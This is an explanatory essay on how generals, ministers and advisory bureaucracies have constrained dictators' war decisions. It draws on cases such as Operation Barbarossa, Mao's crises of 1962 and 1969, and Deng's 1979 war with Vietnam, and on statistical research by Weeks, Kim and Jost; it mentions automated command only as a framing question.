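# How Generals, Cabinets and Bureaucracies Have Limited Dictators' Military Decisions, and What Automated Command Would Change

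## Why a dictator needs other people to wage war

An autocrat, or dictator, is a ruler whom voters cannot remove in free elections. Such rulers often have the last word on war and peace, but other people gather the intelligence, draft the campaign plans, drive the supply trucks and fire the guns. Generals, ministers and officials have sometimes used their position to stop, delay or reshape a military decision, and at other times they have pushed a ruler towards war. Historians study these episodes case by case, and over the past two decades or so political scientists have also compared dictatorships statistically. Automated command means giving AI systems the work that officers do between a ruler's decision and the use of force. It raises the question of which limits on a dictator depend on having officers do that work.

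The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers he used against them, his mamluks or praetorian guards, "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought fear could not replace opinion, because one man's bodily strength reaches only a short way and he needs others to frighten people for him.

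### The stages of a military decision

A military decision passes through six stages: information, deliberation, planning, order, execution and aftermath. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, is a useful case because Hitler faced about as few domestic checks as any modern ruler and still needed people at every stage. *Rejecting Catastrophe*, by the historian Geoffrey Megargee, reconstructs what the German high command knew, planned and did that year.

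Intelligence services and diplomats supply the information, and they can withhold it, shade it or get it wrong. The Germans believed that the Red Army numbered 2 million men; by the day of the invasion it had more than 5 million. On 11 August Franz Halder, chief of the Army General Staff, wrote in his diary that the planners had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360. Megargee gives no sign that anyone hid better figures from Hitler. The staff believed its own figures because of racial contempt, overconfidence after earlier victories and weak intelligence work. In Egypt before the Six-Day War of 1967, by contrast, military officials deceived President Nasser about the army's readiness, while intelligence agencies under his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, were busy spying on Nasser, according to the political scientist Alexander Downes, who draws on research by Risa Brooks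 in a review within Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

Next the ruler may consult a cabinet, a politburo (the top committee of a communist party) or a few trusted advisers. These people can withhold their agreement, and how much that matters depends on the rules and on who can remove whom. Downes points out that under Japan's constitution of 1889, the army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. Hitler had no such body to satisfy, and in 1941 he hardly had to persuade anyone, since most of his generals agreed that the Soviet regime was a long-term threat and that one strong attack would bring it down.

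A general staff is the body of officers that plans operations and turns a decision into orders. It works out what the army can do, when, and with what. A ruler cannot immediately launch an operation that nobody has prepared, so planners can withhold an option by never planning it. For Barbarossa, the planners chose three lines of advance, towards Leningrad, Moscow and the Donets basin, and the generals expected the campaign to take eleven to fourteen weeks.

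The decision must then pass down the chain of command, the people who relay orders from the ruler to those who use force. Any of them can delay an order, soften its wording or refuse to sign it. On 30 March 1941 Hitler told the principal commanders and staff officers for Barbarossa that this would be a war of extermination, in which they were to eliminate Bolshevik commissars and intelligentsia. Megargee finds no hint of resistance from them in any source from the time. Halder's staff later drafted the written order to execute captured commissars.

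After a dictator orders an invasion, field commanders can disobey or hold back effort. So can the people who keep the army supplied, such as quartermasters, railway officials, and staff in the armaments and food ministries. The force that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 depended heavily on them, since it included 3 million Germans, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. The army ran short of men and supplies while it was still willing to fight. By early November 1941, the average infantry division was at 65 percent of its full strength and the average armoured division at 35 percent.

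After a military failure, a ruler's inner circle (the officers, ministers and party leaders whose support keeps him in office) can turn against him. But the ruler may punish them instead. After the offensive against Moscow failed in December 1941, Hitler dismissed a number of generals, including the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, and took command of the army himself.

### Constraints before and after the act

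Being able to withhold something from a ruler does not by itself constrain him. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Applied to war, a constraint is anything that other people do or fail to provide, or that the ruler expects of them, that makes a military decision or its execution differ from what the ruler would otherwise have chosen. The change need not be towards peace. In Manchuria in 1931, Japan's field commanders constrained the prime minister in this sense when they kept advancing after he announced a policy of "non-aggravation".

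A constraint before the act stops or changes a decision before anyone carries it out. A minister's veto, a commander's refusal and a shortage of trucks all work this way, even on a ruler who did not foresee them. A constraint after the act is the prospect of punishment, above all removal from office, for a decision that goes badly. It restrains only a ruler who foresees the punishment. A dictator who is sure of victory, or whose staff has misjudged the odds, will largely ignore it, and a coup after a lost war comes too late to prevent the war. One well-placed insider, such as a quartermaster, may be able to hold up an offensive, whereas removing a dictator usually takes a group of insiders who trust one another enough to act together.

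### Four types of dictatorship

The risk of being removed from power varies greatly from one dictator to another. In the article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether the regime's most powerful people are civilians or military officers.

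| | Insiders can remove the ruler | Insiders cannot reliably remove the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine (the Soviet Union under Brezhnev) | Boss (Iraq under Saddam Hussein) |
| **Military** | Junta (Argentina in 1982) | Strongman (Egypt under Nasser in 1967) |

Bosses and strongmen lead personalist dictatorships, in which the ruler personally controls appointments and the security forces. Weeks argues that civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than military officers are, and that personalist regimes also tend to select leaders who are more willing to use it.

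The Soviet Union changed from one type of dictatorship to another while keeping its ruling party and ideology. In the purges before the war, Stalin dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of senior officers, and he treated the party's leaders just as harshly. Nobody left around him could expect to survive an attempt to remove him. Brezhnev took office in October 1964 after the party leadership forced Khrushchev out, so he governed among colleagues who had shown they could remove a leader. Jessica Weeks of the University of Wisconsin–Madison therefore groups Stalin with Saddam Hussein and Mao among the rulers who need not worry much about insiders, and classifies the Soviet Union after Stalin as a machine.

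Some cases fit Weeks's four regime types badly. Downes argues that Egypt in 1967 was hardly a regime with an unchecked strongman if Amer really kept Nasser from controlling his own army. He also argues for another type, in which a civilian leader faces a military audience. Weeks replied that she classifies constrained regimes by who can remove the leader, so Japan in 1937 counts as a junta even though its prime minister was a civilian. On Egypt, she deferred to country experts. Alex Weisiger, another reviewer in the roundtable, counted how many country-years in Weeks's data the four types cover. Between 1945 and 2000 they cover 2,053, but leave out 1,475 for new and unstable regimes and 1,446 for other stable autocracies, most of them monarchies.

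### Three tests for a constraint

It is easy to assert that insiders held a dictator back, and hard to refute. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) Dahl complained that people can put the belief in a hidden ruling group in a form "virtually impossible to disprove", and stories of quiet resistance inside a general staff carry the same danger. A claim of constraint should therefore pass three tests:

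- The ruler wanted the action.
- Someone stopped or changed it.
- Evidence from the time shows that the objectors made the difference, and not the weather, the enemy or the ruler's own second thoughts.

In August 1941, German generals objected to Hitler's strategy but failed to constrain him. Halder and others wanted to attack Moscow, while Hitler saw more value in Leningrad and Ukraine. They argued, Hitler overruled them, and the army turned south towards Kiev.

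On 13 November 1941, Halder met the chiefs of staff of the army groups and armies at Orsha and proposed advancing to a "minimum" line at least 250 km east of Moscow. Everyone objected, including his own staff. The officers from Army Groups North and South wanted to dig in for the winter, and those from Army Group Centre thought they could try for Moscow and nothing more. When Centre's chief supply officer, Otto Eckstein, warned him about supplies, Halder clapped him on the back and said that war takes a little luck. Halder gave some ground but insisted on attacking until mid-December. The officers constrained Halder, but there is little reason to think they constrained Hitler, who had already admitted to Brauchitsch on 7 November that Germany could not reach its farthest objectives that year.

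### Memoirs, and orders that nobody gave

Evidence from the time is often scarce, and much of the later testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer, such as generals who lost a war and have reason to exaggerate how hard they opposed it. Halder's war diary is a basic source for 1941, but Megargee warns that Halder edited it heavily after the war. Halder also oversaw more than 2,500 historical papers that some 700 former German officers wrote for the US Army, and he told them to remove material that would damage the image of the German armed forces. Megargee wrote *Inside Hitler's High Command* to debunk the popular picture of a superbly professional General Staff ruined by Hitler's folly.

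Generals' memoirs can distort the record in subtle ways. Manstein (1955), in *Erich von Manstein Explains the German Defeat*, grants Hitler "a certain eye for operational openings", of a kind he says is common in military amateurs. His evidence is that Hitler chose Army Group A's plan for the attack on France, which Manstein himself had devised. Many former generals later cited Hitler's stand-fast orders as proof of his inflexibility, but the Australian War Memorial's *By his own account a genius* reports that most senior officers were relieved by the December 1941 order to stand fast before Moscow. Field commanders had proposed pulling back, and Hitler dismissed some of them, but the memoirs make the opposition look broader than it was.

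The generals began revising their own record before the war ended. On 5 October 1941 the army's chief supply officer, Eduard Wagner, said that Hitler's military judgment constantly astonished him, and he expected the war to be mostly over once the army had passed Moscow. On 24 October he wrote that a long, hard war had been foreseeable since the end of the previous year. Halder, who had declared the campaign won on 3 July, told his staff in November that they had known from the start that they could not destroy the enemy completely. His July entry is more believable than his November statement, because nobody trying to improve his reputation would have invented it. In general, letters and minutes from before the outcome was known deserve more weight than recollections, and admissions deserve more weight than boasts.

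Historians can also make the opposite mistake and overlook constraints that worked. In *Man and His Government* (1963), the political theorist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust their conduct to how they expect others to respond. A ruler who expects the generals to refuse an order may never give it, leaving no refusal in the historical record.

Research on punishment for lost wars shares a selection problem with research on audience costs, the punishment a leader suffers at home for escalating a crisis and then backing down. Researchers can observe this punishment only when a leader incurs it, and leaders who face a heavy one take care not to. Using a formal model and simulations, Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, showed that tests based on observed punishments understate both the average size of audience costs and the difference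 between types of regime. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang, 2015) used a statistical model that also estimates the audience costs leaders avoided. It found them for non-democratic leaders too, though they were smaller than for democratic leaders. These estimates do not carry over directly to lost wars, because punishment for backing down makes a leader more likely to press on, whereas punishment for defeat should make a leader more cautious.

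Suppose that two dictators each consider ten risky attacks. The first knows that his politburo would remove him after a defeat, so he orders only the safest attack and wins. The second has nothing to fear from insiders, so he orders all ten, loses five and stays in office. A historian who counts punished rulers would find none in either country, and would miss the nine attacks that the first dictator's politburo prevented.

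The absence of a recorded refusal therefore proves little, since the ruler may have feared the inner circle or may never have wanted the war. A case study can distinguish these explanations only if private papers show that the ruler wanted war and later dropped the idea. Researchers can also compare many dictatorships. If the threat of removal restrains rulers, those who face it should start fewer conflicts than otherwise similar rulers who do not.

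## Do constrained dictators start fewer conflicts?

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She found that "machines", civilian regimes whose insiders can remove the ruler, started no more disputes than democracies did. Juntas, "bosses" (unchecked civilian rulers) and "strongmen" (unchecked military rulers) started more. A later reanalysis supports her finding about bosses but disputes her findings about military rulers.

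### How Weeks measured constraint and conflict

Weeks built two indices from yes-or-no questions about individual dictatorships, using data collected by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), an early draft of a paper on nuclear weapons, lists the eight questions in the personalism index. Three concern appointments: whether high office depended on the leader's personal favour, whether the leader chose most of the politburo or its equivalent, and whether the successor or heir apparent came from the leader's own family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group. Another asks whether country specialists regarded the politburo as a rubber stamp. The remaining four, about armed force, ask whether the leader personally controlled the security forces, whether he had disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to himself, whether the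 regime had killed, jailed or exiled officers who dissented or came from other regions or ethnic groups, and whether a leader who came from the military had shut the officer corps out of most decisions.

The militarism index uses fewer questions, which cover whether the leader was or had been a high-ranking officer, whether officers held cabinet posts unrelated to the armed forces, whether the high command had a say in politics as well as security, and whether civilians filled most of the cabinet or politburo. Regimes that score low on both indices are called machines, and those that score high on both are called strongman regimes. Juntas score high only on militarism, and boss regimes only on personalism.

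The personalism index measures the leader's own power, so it separates Mao and Stalin from Jiang Zemin and Khrushchev. Geddes's typology classifies all four leaders' regimes as single-party.

Weeks then recorded, for each ordered pair of states in each year, whether the first state started a militarised dispute with the second by being the first to threaten or use force. Iraq's conduct towards Kuwait in 1990 is one observation, and Kuwait's conduct towards Iraq that year is another. Her basic model has 901,540 observations, but this number overstates the evidence because each regime contributes one observation a year for every state it might have attacked. The four types of dictatorship cover 627 country-years of machines, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and only 294 of juntas. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, the political scientist Hein Goemans objected that adding so many annual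 observations makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Weeks replied that the strongest known predictors of conflict, such as proximity and trade, are features of pairs of states, so she would have had to leave them out of a simpler dataset.

Many militarised disputes are small, and some are incidents that no leader authorised, so they are imperfect evidence for a theory about leaders' decisions. A state may also move first because it expects an attack. To deal with the smaller incidents, Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, repeated the analysis on disputes in which a state used force, and again on a separate list of international crises that leaves out accidental and unauthorised clashes. The main results stayed the same.

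### The size of the differences

Weeks used a logit model, a standard statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It estimates how each characteristic of a state changes the odds of a dispute, which are the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it does not. A state with a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute with a particular neighbour in a given year has odds of 1 to 99. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied, so a coefficient of 0.832 multiplies them by about 2.30. A negative coefficient lowers the odds.

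The table shows Weeks's estimates with all her controls, which include military capabilities, major-power status, alliances, geography and trade. The last column illustrates what the estimates would mean if a democracy in the same position had a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute that year.

| Regime type | Coefficient | Odds compared with a democracy's | Yearly chance if a democracy's is 1% |
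|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | −0.459 | 0.63 times | 0.6% |
| Junta | 0.515 | 1.67 times | 1.7% |
| Boss | 0.649 | 1.91 times | 1.9% |
| Strongman | 0.832 | 2.30 times | 2.3% |

For most pairs of states the real chance is far below 1 percent. When events are this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so "2.30 times the odds" means nearly the same as "2.3 times as likely".

Comparing dictatorships with one another tells us more about constraint than comparing them with democracies. Among civilian regimes, a boss's odds of starting a dispute are about three times a machine's. Insiders' power to remove the ruler matters much less among military regimes, where a strongman's odds are only about 1.4 times a junta's. A junta's odds are more than two and a half times a machine's, although insiders can remove the ruler in both. In these estimates, the power to remove a ruler is associated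 with restraint mainly when civilians hold it. That fits Weeks's argument that officers see force as a more normal option than civilians do.

The estimates weaken when Weeks compares each pair of states only with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects. For example, it compares how Iraq behaved towards Iran under different types of regime. This removes the influence of anything constant about a pair, such as distance or an old quarrel over a river. The effects of personalist rule shrink, and machines no longer differ from democracies. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method itself, which drops every pair that never had a dispute and can estimate the effect of regime type only from countries that changed type. Even so, the 0.63 in the table should not be read as evidence that machines are more peaceful than democracies, and Weeks concluded only that they are no more belligerent.

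### Do dangerous borders produce both juntas and wars?

Kim argues that military regimes fight more because they tend to arise in states that face territorial claims from their neighbours. Such a state builds a large standing army, and its rulers give the officers money and autonomy, which makes it easier for the officers to seize power. The rulers cannot easily stop them, because the usual protections against a coup, such as promoting loyal officers over able ones, would weaken the army against the neighbour. The territorial dispute also gives the state more occasions to fight. A researcher who ignored the dispute could wrongly conclude that military rule caused the border clashes.

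Kim tested the argument in two steps, first asking where juntas come to power. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival, depending on how Kim measured rivalry. Rivalries over other matters had no clear effect, and territorial rivalry did not predict any other type of dictatorship.

Kim then repeated the comparison of regime types, using 849,862 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1946 to 2000. Without any measure of threat in the model, a junta's odds of starting a dispute were about 1.5 times a machine's. If the two types were alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. After Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, the ratio fell to about 1.3, a gap that would arise by chance 19 percent of the time. When the model included all rivalries, machines appeared slightly more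 aggressive than juntas.

A fall from 1.5 to 1.3 is modest, and there is a serious objection to controlling for rivalry. Way and Weeks warn against controlling for things that a regime causes. In their example from labour economics, a study of how education affects earnings will go wrong if it compares only people in the same occupation, because education helps people get into better-paid occupations. Regimes may similarly cause rivalries. One of Kim's two measures defines a rivalry as at least three militarised disputes over the same issues, so a junta that kept attacking its neighbour would create a rivalry, and controlling for it would hide part of what the junta had done. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen their own position.

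Two of Kim's other results are harder to dismiss. When Kim accounted for lasting differences between pairs of states, juntas were no more aggressive than machines, even without a control for rivalry. And when Kim separated territorial disputes from other disputes, juntas started more than machines only over territory. If officers were generally readier to use force, they should have started more disputes of both kinds. The evidence that military rule in itself makes a dictatorship belligerent is therefore weak.

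The evidence about bosses holds up much better. In all twelve of Kim's models of pairs of states, a boss's odds of starting a dispute were between 1.7 and 2.2 times a machine's. Territorial threat does not explain this gap, which appeared mainly in disputes that had nothing to do with territory. The gap also counts against Brian Lai and Dan Slater's 2006 theory that limits on the leader hardly matter. They argued that military regimes start conflicts because they lack a ruling party to keep society in line and need to rally support. If so, bosses should be about as peaceful as machines.

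Kim's results give less support to the claim that machines behave like democracies. In eleven of the twelve models of pairs of countries, machines started significantly more disputes than democracies did, with odds of starting one roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times as high. When Kim counted disputes per country instead, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Kim's machines also include party regimes with a strong element of personal rule, some of which Weeks's index might classify as bosses. Including them may make Kim's machines look more aggressive than Weeks's.

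Communist ideology, rather than insiders' power to remove the leader, could also explain why machine regimes are cautious. Weisiger counted 387 communist country-years among the 627 for machines, or more than 60 percent. A communist leadership that believes history is on its side has a reason to avoid risky wars, regardless of who can remove the leader. But in Weisiger's preliminary analysis, most of the result seemed to come from non-communist machines, such as Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad.

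Monarchies, which Weeks's four types leave out, were the most peaceful regimes in Kim's data. A boss was about six times as likely as a monarch to start a dispute in a given year. Kim suggests that royal families may maintain a stable coalition by sharing power through consultative councils, which would make monarchies another case of insiders constraining the ruler. Nobody had tested that explanation when Kim wrote.

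### Winning wars and surviving defeat

If fear of removal makes rulers choose their wars carefully, constrained rulers should win more of the wars they fight and be more likely to lose office when defeated. Weeks examined both predictions in *Dictators at War and Peace*, using data she extended back to the interwar years.

Machines were as likely as democracies to win their wars, while bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to lose. This fits the idea that constrained rulers choose their wars carefully. But personalist rulers also often weaken their armies to prevent coups, so they might lose more often even if they chose their wars with equal care.

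The results on leaders' survival bear more directly on punishment. Unconstrained leaders were far more likely to stay in office after a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did after a US-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991. Leaders of juntas lost office after defeat at roughly the same rate as leaders of machines and democracies. Insiders in constrained regimes do seem to remove rulers who lose wars, which is the threat that is supposed to restrain those rulers. The selection problem applies here too, since these figures cover only rulers who went to war and lost.

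Weeks counts only eight wars fought by juntas, three of them defeats, and imperial Japan fought four of the eight. She codes the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat, and the war with China and two border wars with the Soviet Union as draws. Weisiger argues that one could reasonably count the war with China and the 1939 fighting at Nomonhan as defeats, which would give juntas five losses in eight wars. One could also treat all four Japanese wars as a single lost war, which would give juntas three losses in five wars. Either way, juntas would look about as unsuccessful as personalist regimes.

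### Nuclear weapons programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is a different kind of military decision from an attack. It takes years and a great deal of money, and it can bring sanctions, so insiders have many chances to object. Earlier studies found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in how often they sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that those studies missed the differences among dictatorships.

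In their 2012 draft, they calculated the share of years in which regimes without nuclear weapons were pursuing them. They used two sets of dates because researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years by one set and 5.4 percent by the other, compared with 2.1 percent and about 2.7 percent for all other regimes. The link between personalist rule and pursuing nuclear weapons remained after they controlled for the number of a country's land borders. They chose this measure of danger because a regime has little influence over its geography.

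Way and Weeks think that personalist rulers have more to gain from the bomb and fewer people to stop them. An army strong enough to deter foreign enemies is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, whereas a nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists. A ruler who can draw on the treasury at will also may not mind the cost. By one estimate they cite, North Korea was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 percent of its GDP.

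A ruler's past may explain part of the pattern. In a 2015 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons policy, two researchers reported that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. If former rebels are also more likely to become personalist dictators, their own outlook could explain some of the behavior that seems to come from a lack of constraint.

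Deciding to seek a nuclear weapon is also much easier than building one. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* introduces Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, where Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both pursued nuclear weapons and never got them. Few insiders could refuse either ruler a programme, but both rulers still needed engineers and officials who could make one work.

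### Which mechanism, and which came first?

Even where the difference between regime types is well established, as it is between bosses and machines, it does not explain why machines start fewer conflicts. A machine's ruler may fear removal after a defeat. He may have colleagues who talk him out of bad ideas, or he may have been more cautious before he took power, since the people who rise through a party committee differ from those who seize personal control of a state. Goemans made a similar criticism of Weeks's theory, which has four parts: the benefits of winning, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the chances of victory. In the theory, all four push a given regime type in the same direction, so a finding that machines are more peaceful than juntas cannot show which of them mattered. Regime type also changes slowly, and on its own it cannot explain why the same regime went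 to war in one year and stayed at peace in another.

*Checks and Balances*, a chapter in an online textbook that postdates Weeks's work by a decade or more, tests constraint more directly by measuring whether leaders who were more willing to use force started more disputes. It uses her regime categories and newer data on disputes and leaders. The raw rates fit her theory. Bosses and strongmen started disputes most often, democracies were among the least likely to start them, and machines and juntas fell in between. But in machines, as in boss regimes, a leader who was more willing to use force was significantly more likely to start a dispute. In democracies, juntas and strongman regimes, the leader's willingness made little or no difference.

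If this result is right, the civilian insiders of a machine restrain a warlike ruler less well than officers do, which is the reverse of what Weeks argued. But the chapter is better evidence that the question remains open than that Weeks was wrong. Its model controls for the time since a country last started a dispute but not for geography, military strength or alliances. Its result for strongmen is odd, because a ruler whom nobody can check ought to be the one whose own wishes matter most. Most leaders of military regimes also score high on willingness to use force, so there may be too few reluctant ones to compare them with.

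Powerful insiders may also be a result of a ruler's caution rather than its cause. A ruler who intends to take risks abroad has a reason to get rid of anyone who could punish him for failing, while a cautious ruler can safely leave strong colleagues in place. Stalin attacked Finland in November 1939, after his purges, and Weeks presents the decision as the kind of gamble an unconstrained ruler takes. The purges may have freed him to gamble, or the same temperament may have led him to both the purges and the attack.

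Comparing a country with itself over time does not settle whether constrained dictators start fewer conflicts, because a change of regime type usually brings a new ruler too. Khrushchev had to answer to colleagues in a way that Stalin did not, but the two men also differed in other ways. A better test would be to follow one ruler before and after he gained control of appointments and the security forces, and see whether he then did things he had already wanted to do.

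## Advice and information: what staffs and ministries tell the ruler

Mao Zedong's rule nearly provides that test. In 1962 he consulted his diplomats and generals during a crisis with Taiwan and avoided war. By 1969 he had broken up most of the system that advised him, and he started a border conflict with the Soviet Union that went badly. Insiders could not reliably remove him in either year, but by 1969 he had lost much of his access to what his officials knew.

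### How a forecast can restrain a ruler

Advice can restrain a ruler by changing what he wants to do. Suppose a dictator values a neighbouring province at 100 and a failed attack at −100. If he thinks the attack has an 80 percent chance of success, he expects to gain 60. If his general staff convinces him that the chance is only 30 percent, he expects to lose 40, and he drops the plan. The staff has constrained him without a veto, because he would have attacked if he had not heard its forecast.

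It is hard to prove that advice restrained a ruler, because he might have changed his mind without it. The best evidence is a dated document showing that he learned something new and then changed his plans. Accurate advice can also encourage a war if it shows that the enemy is weaker than the ruler thought.

A ruler who fears removal after a defeat still has to know which wars he would lose. *Bureaucracies at War*, by the political scientist Tyler Jost (2024), treats this as a separate problem from accountability. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, but Jost points out that for much of Khrushchev's tenure neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the Presidium (the politburo of the time) or the Defence Council, and that officials struggled to speak candidly in crises. Mao, by contrast, had little to fear from insiders in 1962 and good access to what they knew.

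### Why officials report what pleases

Officials who fear a ruler stop trying to find out what is true. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost said they instead try to learn what the ruler thinks and then look for information that confirms it. If they can do neither, he said, they write a report bland enough to keep them safe whatever happens.

If frightened officials predict victory whatever the facts, their prediction carries no information. A ruler who knows this and thought his chances were 50 percent before reading it should still think so afterwards, and he is no worse off than if he had no advisers. But if he wrongly believes that his officials are right 80 percent of the time, the prediction raises his estimate to 80 percent, and he would be better off with no advisers at all. Jost thinks real rulers make this mistake because people enjoy good news about themselves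 and do not discount it enough.

### Three ways to organise advice

Jost defines national security institutions as the formal and informal rules that govern how diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies deal with the leader. He asks how easily the leader can get information from the agencies, and whether the agencies can see and challenge one another's information.

| Design | How it works | How it goes wrong | Example |
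|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies take part in decisions and check one another's claims | Officials may still be mistaken | India after it set up a National Security Council in the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader, but they share little | Biased reports go unchallenged | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | The leader decides without the agencies | Available information never reaches him, and officials stop looking for more | China during the Cultural Revolution |

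Pakistan's attempt to seize the Kargil heights in Kashmir in 1999 shows the weakness of a siloed system. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif believed the incursion would not provoke a strong diplomatic response. Pakistani diplomats knew it would, but the system gave them little chance to test the army's case before he approved the operation. Mastro (2025) notes in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, that Jost also has a fourth type, "dictatorial", but spends little time on it because it is rare.

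Jost argues that many leaders avoid integrated institutions, even though these provide the best information, because they also give officials the means to hurt the leader. An official who sits in on decisions and knows what other agencies know can argue against the leader in front of other powerful people, leak damaging facts, or help organise a coup. A leader can accept that risk if he does not fear his officials. If he does, he will choose a siloed system when foreign threats make their information valuable, and a fragmented one when his survival depends mainly on domestic politics.

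Elected leaders face the same choice, though they have less to fear than dictators do. President Lyndon Johnson moved his main discussions of Vietnam from the National Security Council to a small Tuesday lunch because, he later said, council meetings leaked "like a sieve".

### What the data can establish

Jost coded the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. In his statistical analysis, a leader miscalculated if he or she started an international crisis and the state failed to achieve its main goals. By his count, this happened in more than half of the crises that states have started since the Second World War. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start such failed crises than states with siloed or fragmented ones. In Mastro's view, the most important statistical result is that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than regime type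 does.

The measure is based on results, whereas a miscalculation is a false belief. Jost told ChinaTalk that it is a mistake to judge a single decision by how it turned out, since a bet with a 5 percent chance of success is bad even when it succeeds. Luck should largely average out over many crises, but the measure still cannot distinguish a misinformed ruler from one who knew the odds and gambled anyway, or from one whose real goal differed from his stated goal.

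The other difficulty is that leaders choose their institutions. By Jost's own account, leaders who feel threatened by their officials avoid integrated systems. Insecure leaders may also pick more fights abroad for unrelated reasons, such as a need to look strong, in which case insecurity would cause both the poor advice and the failed crises. Personality alone is a less likely explanation, because nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move to a different type, most of them after years in office. Finding out whether better information would have changed a decision requires looking at individual cases.

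### Mao in 1962 and 1969

In the spring of 1962, four years into the Great Leap Forward, China's economy was in ruins. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, thought he had a last chance to invade the mainland. Mao learned of the preparations through intelligence. The Politburo, the Central Military Commission (the party body that controls the army) and smaller policy groups met, and diplomats and officers spoke fairly candidly. Foreign Minister Chen Yi suspected that Chiang was acting without American support.

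China mobilised troops openly and asked the Americans about their intentions through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. The reply, which President Kennedy had personally approved, made clear that the United States was not backing an invasion. Jost found that the Chinese cable reporting the reply went to Mao, the senior members of the Politburo, the intelligence service and the military commission. Mao had used force in earlier crises over Taiwan but did not in this one.

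The dated cable is good evidence that a ministry supplied information Mao lacked, but weaker evidence that the ministry stopped a war he wanted, because Chiang was the one planning to attack and Mao had to decide how to respond. The claim that the message greatly influenced Mao comes partly from the memoirs of Wang Bingnan, the ambassador who received it, who had an obvious interest in presenting it as important.

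After 1962 Mao worried that the party would lose its revolutionary zeal when he died. He made decisions in smaller groups, and then attacked the bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. Meanwhile China's quarrel with Moscow worsened, and in 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Mao decided to strike first to deter the Soviets, and in March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the north-eastern border.

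The Soviets escalated instead. By August they had opened another front on China's western border, and by autumn they were making veiled nuclear threats. Jost found no sign in Soviet records from before March that Moscow had been about to attack, and reports that Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted how serious the Soviet threat was. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Mao and other leaders left Beijing in October for fear of a nuclear strike, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

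After the fighting began, Mao did ask for expert advice. He told four marshals with long experience of practical policy to study the situation, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*. All four had come under criticism during the Cultural Revolution. One was Chen Yi, whose ministry had handled the Warsaw channel in 1962.

*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) uses the crises of 1962 and 1969 to show the difference between integrated and fragmented advice. The comparison is useful because Mao broke up the advisory system out of fear for the party's future at home, so he probably did not do it to make a fight with Moscow easier. But Mao also had reason to be careful in 1962, after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, and by 1969 he faced a more threatening neighbour. The evidence is consistent with the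 claim that better advice would have restrained him, but two crises are not enough to separate the effect of advice from the effects of these other changes.

### Deng's war with Vietnam

Deng Xiaoping inherited the damaged system. He and Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor, competed for power in the late 1970s, and neither had much reason to rebuild a bureaucracy that might side with the other. In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam to punish it for invading Cambodia and for its growing ties with the Soviet Union. Deng planned a short campaign that would "teach a lesson", as he believed China had done in its 1962 border war with India.

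The army eventually reached its tactical objectives, but slowly and with heavy casualties. The war, which was meant to display the army's strength, showed how badly the Cultural Revolution had weakened it. Vietnamese records quoted by Jost describe Vietnam as the side that had taught the lesson.

Jost identifies several failures of advice. Deng did not understand the state of his army until about January, and he learned of it mostly through informal channels because people were afraid to speak openly in formal meetings. Nobody seems to have asked what Vietnam would conclude if the army performed poorly. Chinese leaders also misread the United States. When Deng visited in January, President Carter urged him not to invade. Carter suggested instead moving troops to the border and carrying out limited operations, which might draw Vietnamese forces away from Cambodia without the same international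 backlash.

Deng had heard about his army's weakness and about American opposition before the invasion, and he went ahead. Jost argues that he did so because he had already committed himself politically and could not easily retreat. If so, the timing of advice matters as much as its accuracy. A warning in November might have changed the plan, but from the same warning in January Deng mainly learned how much backing down would hurt him.

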